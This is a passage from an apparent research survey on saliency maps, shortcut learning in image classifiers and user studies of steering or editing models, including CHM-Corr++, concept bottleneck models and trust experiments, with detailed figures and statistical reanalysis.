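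Ying and colleagues also compared plausibility with accuracy across about four million predictions. When maps were faithful to the model, its predictions were right about 90% of the time for highly plausible maps and about 12.5% of the time for highly implausible ones. When maps were not faithful, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. A plausible map is therefore good evidence that a prediction is right only if someone has checked that the map is faithful.

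The tests are another weak point. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examined four sets of questions that researchers in this field use to detect shortcuts. On the two drawn from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, 64% to 68% of the models' right answers did not depend properly on the relevant objects, and the share was higher on the other two. A model can therefore score higher on such a test without using the picture any better.

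### Better maps and better diagnoses

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, measured both saliency maps and accuracy on chest X-rays. In one task, networks detected an enlarged heart in images from two hospitals. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital, and in testing 90% came from the other, so a network that relied on recognising the hospital would often be wrong in testing. The marks excluded the edges of the image, where the hospitals' X-rays differed visibly. In the other task, networks detected pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. The marks for this task were boxes around the signs of disease.

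The study compared ordinary training with several ways of using the marks. GradMask resembles Ross's penalty but uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. "Shuffled surroundings" means training on images whose pixels outside the marked area are in random order. ActDiff shows the network both the full and the shuffled image and penalises differences between its internal representations of the two. Map overlap is the area the map and the mark share, divided by the area they cover together.

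| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: map overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross's gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

An AUC of 0.20 is far below chance, which shows how heavily the ordinary pneumonia network relied on the direction of the beam. GradMask gave the best map for pneumonia, but its AUC was no better than chance. ActDiff gave by far the best AUC, with a slightly worse map than ordinary training. For the heart, shuffling the surroundings gave the highest AUC but did not improve the map. Results with this method varied a lot between runs.

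Saliency maps and accuracy improved together on artificial images where the shortcut was a box in a corner, well away from the evidence. Real shortcuts may overlap with the evidence. For example, a difference in equipment could change the contrast of the whole X-ray, including the marked area, and telling the network where to look would not remove it. Viviano and colleagues add that a network may learn a pattern inside the marked area and then respond to similar patterns outside it.

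### How a map can change while reliance stays the same

A gradient describes only small changes to the input. Suppose a boat classifier computes

score = object + 3 × (3w² − 2w³)

where w is the amount of water, from 0 to 1. The gradient for water is 18w(1 − w), which is zero at w = 0 and at w = 1. If every training photograph contains either no water or a full background of it, Ross's penalty is zero and the gradient map leaves the water blank. Yet removing all the water still lowers the score by 3.

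*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proved a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models for smooth functions. Even if the gradients are zero at the training examples, larger changes to the input can affect the output unless the function is very smooth everywhere. Developers can make a network smoother by penalising large parameters, but this can also weaken its response to relevant evidence.

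Training can also directly change what a saliency map highlights. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, trained classifiers of chest X-rays, eyes and faces to produce maps that highlighted the edges of the image. Most of the models learned to do this without performing worse, probably because a decision between two classes depends on the difference between their scores. If training adds the same amount at the edges to both scores, each class's map shifts to the edges but the decision stays the same. When Piland and colleagues subtracted one class's map from the other's, the resulting map highlighted more plausible regions, such as the area around the eyes.

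### Three shortcuts and four measures

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how often this gap appears between what a saliency map shows and what the network relies on. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained ResNet-18 and vision transformer networks to name the clothing. Each training set had one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top-left corner, a type of background that went with the type of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

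They applied the four terms from VisFIS one at a time. Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the images the network trains on, by showing it the clothing on a plain background or the scene with the clothing covered. Invariance and Alignment leave the images alone and constrain the network's gradient map. For each trained network, Dembinsky and colleagues measured four things:

- Robustness: accuracy when the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
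- Reliance: accuracy on the clothing alone minus accuracy on the shortcut alone.
- Plausibility: the share of the map's total score that falls on the clothing.
- Fidelity: whether removing the pixels with the highest scores changes the prediction sooner than removing those with the lowest.

Constraining the map raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on clothing alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose λ by accuracy on images where the shortcut was random, and a user who had many such images could train on them directly.

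Training on clothing alone worked best against the square and against backgrounds that nearly always matched the label. In these cases it also usually shifted the model's reliance from the shortcut to the clothing. It worked less well against the tint, which also colours the clothing and so remains when the background is removed. Uncertainty rarely helped. Using all four terms together improved some results with the square, but often caused a larger drop in accuracy on images with the original shortcut. The researchers did not tune the four weights jointly, so a better combination may exist.

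The gains in plausibility were clearest in maps computed from gradients, the same method the training used to compute its target. They were weaker and less consistent in maps from methods that hide parts of the image, such as occlusion and SHAP. If the networks had really switched to using the clothing, those maps should have improved as well. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

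Fidelity was not a reliable measure of whether the training worked, either. With backgrounds that matched the label 95% of the time, training on clothing alone improved robustness and reliance but lowered fidelity for all six kinds of map. With an equally predictive square, using all four terms improved everything except fidelity. The map probably shifted to the clothing more than the network's reliance did, so it no longer showed how much the network still used the square. An ordinary network that relies on the square can have a very faithful map, because the map highlights the square.

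Constraining the map is sometimes more effective than this. In Ying and colleagues' experiment on generated scenes, Alignment alone raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the answer frequencies changed. Their models received a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels, so the penalty applied to whole objects. Such a penalty may be harder to satisfy without changing the answer. Dembinsky and colleagues also used artificial images, and they did not test natural shortcuts.

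### When retraining works, and its price

The more successful methods change what the network sees during training, so that the shortcut stops predicting the label. Heo and colleagues did this without removing the irrelevant area. For each training image, a program searches for the change to the marked pixels that most damages the prediction, and the network then learns to give the right answer despite that change.

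Ordinary networks partly used the background when classifying photographs of diseased and healthy leaves. When Heo and colleagues replaced the background with a uniform colour, accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% after ordinary training, 68.2% after training with Ross's gradient penalty and 78.5% after training with worst-case changes.

Random changes are less reliable when the irrelevant area is large. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model in which D irrelevant inputs all equal the label exactly, and one relevant input equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. After training with random changes to the irrelevant inputs, the relevant input has a weight of

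K / (K + D)

With K = 10, this is 50% for 10 irrelevant inputs but only 1% for 990. Finding the worst change also becomes harder as the area grows. On a difficult version of the digit test, where half of each image was a decoy, worst-case changes alone gave 67.6% accuracy and the gradient penalty alone gave 72.5%. Combining them gave 96.9%, so constraining a map can be useful alongside changes to the images.

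Removing a shortcut can have a serious drawback. In a collection of skin photographs, about half of the harmless lesions appear next to a coloured patch, but none of the cancers do. Heo and colleagues marked the patches as irrelevant and measured accuracy for each group.

| Training | Harmless, no patch | Harmless, with patch | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
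| Worst-case changes | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| Both | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

The ordinary network seems to have treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, which caused false alarms but also helped it catch cancers. With the gradient penalty, the share of cancers it missed rose from 20% to 37%, while its average accuracy hardly changed. Checking a retrained medical model therefore requires looking at each group separately.

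Retraining should lower performance somewhat on familiar data, because a test that contains the shortcut favours networks that use it. Dembinsky and colleagues often found such drops alongside better robustness. But retraining can also lower performance when there is no shortcut to remove. When Viviano and colleagues trained on X-rays where the direction of the beam was unrelated to pneumonia, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.76. ActDiff, the best method when the shortcut was present, lowered it to 0.60, and shuffling the surroundings lowered it to 0.50, which is chance. The two gradient penalties left it almost unchanged at 0.75.

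## Controlled experiments in which people steer the model

In most run-time experiments so far, the region came from a benchmark or an experimenter, and nobody had to use the result to make a decision. Researchers have often expected that control would help people decide. For example, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) hypothesized that people perform better with interactive explanations than with static ones. For images, the most direct test is the 2024 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which users chose which parts of a photograph a bird classifier compared.

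### A classifier that compares patches

The study used CHM-Corr, a classifier that Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, designed so that its explanation is part of its calculation. They tested it on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. To name the bird in a new photograph, CHM-Corr takes four steps:

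1. It turns the whole photograph into a vector and finds the 50 training images with the most similar vectors.
2. It divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and finds the matching patch in each of the 50 candidates, such as a beak for a beak.
3. It selects the patches that seem most important for each candidate and measures how similar they are to their matches. The five highest similarities add up to the candidate's score.
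4. It ranks the candidates by score. The most common species among the top 20 becomes the label.

The explanation displays up to five training images of the chosen species, with boxes around the patches that produced their scores. The boxes show what the ranking relied on, which a heatmap computed afterwards may not. But the first step uses the whole photograph, so the background can still affect which candidates the classifier considers. CHM-Corr identified 83.3% of the test birds correctly, compared with 85.8% for an ordinary network.

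Nguyen and colleagues then asked lay people to judge whether a label was right. Half the labels were wrong. About 60 people tested each kind of explanation, with 30 photographs each.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no explanation | 65.5% |
| Training images most similar as a whole | 64.8% |
| CHM-Corr's training images without boxes | 65.7% |
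| CHM-Corr's training images with boxes | 69.7% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the boxes, which added four points, a statistically significant gain. Users of the full explanation rejected 53.5% of wrong labels, compared with 41.2% for people without an explanation, but they also accepted slightly fewer of the right ones. The boxes made no significant difference on the everyday objects of ImageNet, but for birds the static explanation was a strong baseline for testing whether steering helps.

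### Choosing the patches

CHM-Corr sometimes compares patches of background, or parts of the bird that do not distinguish it from similar species. Nguyen and colleagues built CHM-Corr++, an interface that lets users correct this by selecting patches on the 7 × 7 grid. The classifier then makes a new prediction from those patches, and the interface shows the new label with a new set of boxed training images. Users can repeat this as often as they like.

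In one example, the photograph shows a cardinal. The classifier predicts "Summer Tanager", another species with red males, when it uses only patches from the bird's body. When the user selects patches covering both the body and the beak, the prediction changes to "Cardinal". The user now knows that the first prediction depended on leaving out the beak, which is a good reason to reject it.

Eighteen people took part, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning. They made 1,400 decisions in batches of 20, called submissions. The photographs came from a set of 600, half of which CHM-Corr had labelled correctly. With the static version, users saw the original label and its explanation. With the interactive version, they could also steer the model, and did so 1.93 times per photograph on average. In both versions, users finished by accepting or rejecting the original label.

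| Original label | Static explanation | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The overall difference was 0.89 points, with a p-value of 0.749. If steering had no effect, about three in four studies of this size would show a difference at least this large. Steering also did not help users notice wrong labels, which was the harder part of the task. They accepted about 40% of the wrong labels with or without steering.

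In normal use, far fewer labels would be wrong than in the study. If CHM-Corr were right 83.3% of the time and users accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as in the study, users would be right 81.0% of the time with static explanations and 82.2% with steering. Accepting every label would make them right 83.3% of the time. People might reject fewer labels if they saw fewer wrong ones, but these figures show that a small gain in the experiment might be worth little in practice.

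### When the answer changes

Nguyen and colleagues also divided the steering decisions by what happened to the classifier's answer:

| Original label | Answer after steering | User accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong label | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right label | 65.43% |

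Users seem to have treated a stable answer as a sign that the label was right, which helped them with correct labels but misled them with wrong ones. In one case, steering changed a correct "Rufous Hummingbird" to "Anna Hummingbird", which gave users a reason to reject the correct label. However, the photographs in each row differ, so some of the variation may reflect how hard the birds were to identify. Even when steering produced the right species, users accepted the original wrong label about a third of the time.

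The published averages allow a rough estimate of how well a label's stability indicated that it was right. For the rows to average to the totals in the previous table, about 74% of right labels must have stayed the same, and between 53% and 72% of wrong labels must have changed. Someone who accepted every stable label and rejected every changed one, without looking at the bird, would then have been right 64% to 73% of the time. Users could be about as accurate with a static explanation, so steering could help only if it gave them information they could not already see.

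### What the null result rules out

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that steering has no effect. The published table gives enough information to calculate which effects remain plausible. There were 28 submissions with static explanations and 42 with steering. Their scores had standard deviations of 12.36 and 10.42 points, or about 11.2 when pooled. If the 70 submissions are independent, then

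standard error = 11.2 × √(1/28 + 1/42) ≈ 2.74

95% interval = 0.89 ± 2.0 × 2.74 ≈ −4.6 to +6.4

The study's results therefore make a gain of ten points very unlikely, but they are consistent with a gain of four points, the amount the boxes added in the earlier study, or a loss of four points. For wrong labels alone, the same calculation gives an interval of −8.9 to +7.5 points, so steering could have made people noticeably better or worse at catching mistakes without the study detecting it.

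The submissions were probably not independent, since 18 people produced all 70. A person who is good at recognising birds will tend to score well every time, so four submissions from one person contain less information than one submission from each of four people. If each person used only one version of the interface, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of submissions per person and ρ is the correlation between two submissions from the same person. Here m is about 3.9. The study does not report ρ, but an assumed value of 0.3 would increase the standard error by 37% and widen the interval to about −6.6 to +8.4 points.

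### Why steering may not have helped

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the birds in CUB are mostly centred and clearly visible, so the classifier was usually already using the right part of the image. They expect steering to be more useful in complex scenes where a model has difficulty finding the relevant pixels.

The other reason is the classifier itself. Steering reranks the 50 candidates but adds no new ones, so no choice of patches can produce the right species if it is not among them. Even if it is, it may have too few images to become the most common species in the top 20. In one example from the study, the classifier first labeled a chipping sparrow a Baird sparrow. As the user tried different patches, the answer changed to clay-colored sparrow, vesper sparrow and savannah sparrow, but never to chipping sparrow. A user can tell from these changes that the classification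 is uncertain, but not which species is in the picture.

Users may also have chosen unhelpful patches. In the 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of CHM-Corr that always compared five body parts that bird guides consider important, such as the beak and tail. It was 81.5% accurate, compared with 83.3% for the version that chose patches automatically. Using 15 body parts raised accuracy only to 82.3%. The parts people consider important are therefore not always the best ones for the classifier, although a person, unlike this version, can adapt the choice to each bird.

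The participants had expertise in machine learning but not in birds. They were well prepared to understand the interface, but choosing the patches that separate two similar sparrows requires knowing how the sparrows differ. The study therefore provides little evidence about how experienced birdwatchers would do with the same tool.

Users also got no credit for finding the right species. Someone who steered the classifier from "Summer Tanager" to "Cardinal" scored one point for rejecting the original label, the same as someone who saw only the static explanation and thought the beak looked wrong. This scoring made the two versions easy to compare, but it didn't measure whether steering led to a better final answer, which may be its main benefit.

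Steering may also make the model's evidence less independent of the user's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that the value of AI help depends partly on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. Suppose a user and a model are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are right about 84% of the time when they agree. If they rely on exactly the same evidence and always agree, they are still right only 70% of the time. A user who directs the model to patches they have already studied may move it towards the second case. This remains a conjecture because the bird study did not measure the overlap.

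### When only the user knows which object matters

*GazeGPT* (Konrad, Padmanaban and colleagues, 2024) tests a situation in which the model cannot determine where to look. The researchers built glasses that track the wearer's gaze and send pictures centred on what the wearer is looking at to GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. Several of the researchers worked for Zinn Labs, which makes the glasses.

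Twelve people stood in front of a large television showing a 9 × 9 grid of dog photographs. The system highlighted one dog, and the participant selected it by looking at it, turning their head or turning their body. GPT-4V then chose its breed from a list of 81. It was right 40% of the time when participants used their gaze and about 15% when they used their head or body. Participants who named the breeds themselves, one dog at a time, were right 22% of the time.

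The difference comes from how accurately people can point. In a separate test, people missed the target by just under 2 degrees of visual angle on average when pointing with their gaze, and by more than 7 when pointing with their head or body. Each dog photograph was 8 degrees wide, so an error of 7 degrees from its centre would land on a neighbouring dog. Steering made a large difference here because the picture contained 81 possible subjects and the question could have referred to any of them.

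The score counted GPT-4V's answers, not judgements participants made after hearing them, so the experiment does not show that steering helps people make better decisions. The system specified which dog participants should select, and no group received a static explanation. The experiment supports the idea that steering is useful when the user knows something about the question that the model does not. In the bird study, the image given to both the user and the classifier made clear which bird the question was about.

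### Redrawing the attention map

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) tested steering with a model that answers questions about pictures. The 90 participants, in six groups of 15, predicted whether the model would answer correctly, completing 10,513 trials in total. One group saw no explanations. Another saw maps of the model's attention, and a third saw the same maps but could also redraw them, a condition called active attention. The remaining groups saw other kinds of explanation or a combination of them all.

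In a steering trial, the user saw the picture, the question and the model's attention map, predicted whether the model's answer would be right, and rated their confidence. The system then revealed the model's answer and the correct one. The user drew a new map to try to correct the model's answer if it was wrong, or change it if it was right, and the model answered again.

The model represents the picture as a 14 × 14 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, called features. It multiplies these numbers by the value the user has drawn for that cell:

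new features(i, j) = drawn map(i, j) × original features(i, j)

A value of 0 removes the cell's features, and a value of 0.5 halves them. Removing a cell's features is less thorough than covering that part of the picture, because the network has already processed the whole image and each cell's features can include information from its surroundings.

Explanations in general helped people predict the model's performance, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the model was wrong. That result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test counted individual trials and each person completed many.

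People who could redraw the map were more confident in their first predictions than the other groups with explanations, but they were no more accurate than people who only saw the map. Alipour and colleagues report that the steering group's average accuracy was lower than that of the other groups, but they give no significance test for this comparison. Higher confidence without higher accuracy could be a problem because confident users may check the model's answers less carefully.

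The timing of the predictions limits what the study can show about decisions. Users made their first prediction on each question before they steered, so its accuracy reflects what they had learned from steering on earlier questions. Their second predictions, about how the model would respond to their own map, improved substantially during the session, but they made these predictions after seeing the correct answer, and the other groups had no equivalent task.

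Steering also took time. In sessions of at most an hour, the steering group completed an average of 68 trials, compared with 122 for people who only saw the map, and so had fewer questions from which to learn how the model behaved. Alipour and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The drawn map changes how the model uses the picture but not how it interprets the question, and one round of feedback per question may be too little.

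### Later experiments with editable concepts

Larger experiments have since tested a related kind of control, in which users correct what a model has detected instead of choosing where it looks. A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether an image or text has each of a set of named features, called concepts, and then computes the label from those concepts alone. If the model misses a bird's striped chest, the user can switch "striped chest" on and see whether the predicted species changes.

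Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two such experiments with 705 people in total. One group of participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another classified photographs as one of two sparrow species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to four levels of support:

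| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Letting users edit the concepts made almost no difference compared with only showing them. This matches the result of the bird-patch study, which had far fewer participants and a different kind of control. Users did edit sensibly, though. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right.

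About a third of the people who could edit never did. Those who edited at least once were 86% accurate on the sparrows, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the label. But people who choose to use a tool may be more careful or motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, because leaving out the non-users did not improve the results for emails. That argument is not conclusive, because careful attention may matter more for unfamiliar sparrows than for emails. Self-selection would also complicate a comparison between the 86% and the 82% for everyone who saw fixed concepts.

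*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the value of the player's hand. One version of the model gave the best advice 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. Of the 52 people who could edit the concepts, only 23 did.

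When players edited a concept, they agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves, compared with 77.1% when they did not, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Among people who used the less accurate model and had editable concepts without a saliency map, those who edited scored 84.3% and those who did not scored 75.7%, which suggests a possible benefit. With the more accurate model, people who saw the concepts but could not change them scored highest, at 91.0%. Each group had only 13 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Furby and colleagues warn that editing may lead people to trust a model too much, since it increased agreement without a clear gain in accuracy.

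### A design that would settle the question

The four conditions that Bogani and colleagues used are a good starting point for a larger test of steering by region. Researchers would randomly assign people to no help, the label alone, a static explanation or a steerable model, using the same pictures and classifier throughout. Their analysis would need to account for differences between people and between pictures, and include everyone given the steerable model, whether or not they steered it.

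A fifth condition would show whether control itself matters. In CHM-Corr++, users who steered saw about three predictions for each photograph, while users with static explanations saw one, so any advantage could come from the extra predictions. Each person in the fifth group would see the sequence of predictions that someone in the steering group had produced, but would not choose any patches. If both groups did equally well, a program could vary the patches automatically and save users the effort.

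Some pictures should make the right region hard for the model to find, such as crowded scenes or photographs with a known shortcut. Before the experiment, the researchers would check how often a well-chosen region corrects the model's answer. If it rarely does, a null result would mainly reflect the model's limits. Other pictures should be ordinary and well centred, to test whether steering does harm when the model answers correctly without it.

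Users should judge the model's first answer and also give their own final answer, such as the name of the species. Researchers should report how long each decision took, and report accuracy separately for right and wrong first answers and for people with and without knowledge of the subject. The share of first answers that are wrong should be close to the share in normal use, or the researchers should reweight the results to match it.

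Such an experiment needs many more people than the bird study had. If scores vary as much as they did there, detecting a four-point difference between two conditions with 80% probability would take about 125 people per condition, each making 20 decisions. Comparing steering with the extra-predictions group would probably take more people, because part of any benefit from steering may come from seeing several answers.

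## Studies of trust, understanding and effort when users have control

Even if steering rarely makes people's decisions more accurate, it might help them understand the model better, trust it more appropriately or find the work easier. Most of the evidence on these benefits comes from questionnaires and interviews, which can show that people want control or feel that they have it. Testing whether they use it well requires a task with known answers.

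### Wanting control and feeling in control

People often ask for control unprompted. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students learned to read a language model's internal states. The students could see what information was present at each stage but not whether the model used it, and several said they wanted a way to change a state to find out.

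Control can also make people think more highly of a system that has not improved. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) review earlier studies of this in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In one, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. In another, people who could adjust a program that recommends research papers rated the same recommendations as more relevant.

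*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) asked a small group of people who use AI for creative work what a sense of agency meant to them. They most often mentioned control over the process, and one described it as getting the AI to follow instructions reliably. By that definition, someone can feel in control of a model while pointing it at the wrong region. Similarly, people who redrew attention maps in Alipour and colleagues' experiment were more confident than other users but no more accurate.

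### Filters, labels and editable images

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, compared several kinds of control. They showed 24 people explanations of how a model identifies birds, in the form of heatmaps, bar charts of named features, or patches that the model had learned from training images. Each explanation came in a static version and three interactive ones:

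- Filtering: a slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- Overlays: pointing at the explanation showed the name or position of the body part in question.
- Counterfactuals: six menus changed features of the bird, such as the colour of its wing, and the picture, explanation and predicted species updated to match.

Only the counterfactuals resemble steering, because filters and overlays don't change the input or the prediction. All 12 explanations were mock-ups, which let the researchers control what participants saw. Each participant spent about two minutes with each explanation.

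Participants preferred overlays to both the static version and the counterfactuals. Twelve said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming, and 12 found the counterfactuals overwhelming. A single edit could change several things at once, and 11 participants struggled to tell which edit caused which change. In 61 of 72 trials, participants made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next.

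That is a sensible way to isolate causes, but someone who works this way sees at most seven of the 64 (2⁶) pictures that six menus with two options each can produce. They can also miss interactions between features. Suppose a classifier labels a bird "cardinal" if it has a red head or a red wing. If the bird has both, changing either colour alone leaves the label the same, so the user may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest allowing only one edit at a time, which would reduce confusion but make this mistake harder to discover.

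Editing helped some participants understand the explanation itself. The static bar charts, which crossed out features missing from the picture, confused sixteen participants. Six participants came to read the chart more accurately by editing the bird and watching the chart change. Twenty also said that the counterfactuals were useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. However, participants' ratings of how well each version helped them understand the model did not differ significantly. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the study could not test whether participants' ideas about a real model were correct.

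Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believe. The study did not measure how often this happens, but the risk probably grows with the number of edits available.

### Correcting a system that makes mistakes

Giving people control can also lower their opinion of a system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes around faces, presented as an AI system's output. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and included mistakes in 18 of the 90 photographs.

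Some participants only said whether each result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told this second group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. In fact, the researchers had set the system's accuracy in advance to rise from 70% to 90%, stay at 80% or fall from 90% to 70%, regardless of the corrections.

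People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy. They also trusted it less, as measured by their agreement with three statements, such as that it performs reliably. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether accuracy rose or fell after feedback, although participants noticed those changes. The researchers had expected trust to rise when the system improved.

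Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes more time than confirming a correct result, so people remember the mistakes better. Participants may also have found the corrections tedious. Too little trust can be harmful, and the researchers cite a case in which train operators switched off alarms they distrusted and accidents increased.

The 2020 study left one question open, because the people who corrected boxes were also the only ones who believed that the system was learning. The July 2026 paper separates these two factors and adds a different task:

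| Experiment | Participants | Task | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 online workers | Checking boxes around faces | Whether people corrected boxes or only judged them, and whether they believed the system was learning |
| 2 | 144 online workers | Checking whether a text came from a history or a computer science textbook | No feedback, correcting the label, or also editing the five words that counted most |
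| 3 | 94 computer science students | The same texts in varying order | As in experiment 2 |

Accuracy was 80% in every round. The text labels came from a real but simple classifier that never learned from the feedback, although participants who gave feedback believed it did.

In the first experiment, believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes viewed the system's change more negatively than people who only judged the results, but the difference was barely significant. The difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance, and trust did not differ significantly. The paper's abstract still reports that feedback lowered both trust and estimated accuracy, but the good evidence for that comes from the 2020 study. Two of the four groups in the first experiment also reuse data from that study, so the experiment is not an independent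 confirmation.

In both text experiments, the amount of feedback people gave had no significant effect on trust, estimated accuracy or how relevant they found the classifier's words. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because the text task was more subjective than the face task. A face is either in the box or not, but people can reasonably disagree about the five most relevant words, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the system than correcting it. This is plausible, but none of the experiments varied only subjectivity. The text task also included an explanation of each label, unlike the face task. And a borderline result in one experiment and null results in two others don't show that the effects really differ.

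A clearer result was that participants in all groups thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, when neither was changing. If users report that a model has improved since they began correcting it, its developers still need to measure whether it has.

### Checking a model's reasoning without changing it

The strongest gain in measured performance comes from a study where users had no influence on the model. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 students to check a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student judged ten solutions in one of four formats and identified the step with the error in any wrong solution.

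| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps, with highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of connected steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures. The differences in time between pairs of formats were not significant. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for both accuracy measures and for time, probably in error, but it reports separate values for the comparisons with plain text.

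Locating the wrong step is a more informative measure than judging whether a solution is correct, because nine of the ten solutions each student judged contained an error. Someone who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any group was. With only one correct solution per student, the study also provides little evidence about whether the interactive formats made people reject good reasoning.

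Students could move back and forth through the steps, but clicking a button did not change the solution or run the model, because the researchers had generated every page in advance from solutions with known errors. This is inspection, and it works here because students can compare each step with the problem. If a bathroom is ten tiles wide and the solution uses twelve, a student can spot the mistake without knowing anything about the model.

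Steering is a way to test whether the model's answer depends on a particular piece of information. A student who confirms that every written step is correct may still not know whether the model used those steps to reach its answer.

The result may also be due more to presentation than to interaction. The interactive formats added colours, a summary of the problem and, in one case, a diagram. No group saw these features on a page without buttons, so their effect cannot be separated from that of moving through the steps. Students rated the code format the most engaging but located the most errors with the diagram, so no format was clearly best.

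### Sliders for internal features

*From Attribution to Action* tested steering inside CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, with eight machine-learning researchers and engineers. The tool used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits CLIP's internal vector into components meant to represent one recognisable thing each, such as "woman" or visible writing. Users saw which components had contributed most to a prediction and could adjust each one with a slider:

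new activation = old activation × (1 + m)

The slider sets m between −1, which removes the component, and 1, which doubles it.

Participants investigated two faults. In one, writing placed over a picture made CLIP misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the prediction towards lower-status jobs. Participants first looked at the components without sliders and then tried to correct the predictions. All eight corrected both, averaging 2.1 attempts for the first fault and 1.5 for the second. Seven did so by suppressing components they suspected, and only two tried strengthening the right ones.

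This success rate is less impressive because the tool displayed the true label, so participants could keep moving sliders until the prediction matched it. One person corrected the writing fault on the fourth attempt without identifying the fault or the component responsible. In ordinary use, the user doesn't know the right answer and could just as easily move the sliders to a wrong one. Three participants pointed out that correcting the prediction for one picture does not show that the change helps with others, and three worried that adjusting one component would affect the rest.

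Steering seemed to give people better reasons for trust. Before they had the sliders, the two participants who expressed strong trust in the explanations said they found them plausible and coherent. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded to their changes, which is direct evidence of what the model relies on. But the sliders always came second, so practice may account for part of this shift. The study also did not test whether people trusted the model more when it was right than when it was wrong.

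Only one participant understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the network's weights, and another thought it retrained the model. These misunderstandings did not stop them from correcting the pictures, but a user who believes that a temporary change is permanent may expect the model to get the next picture right.

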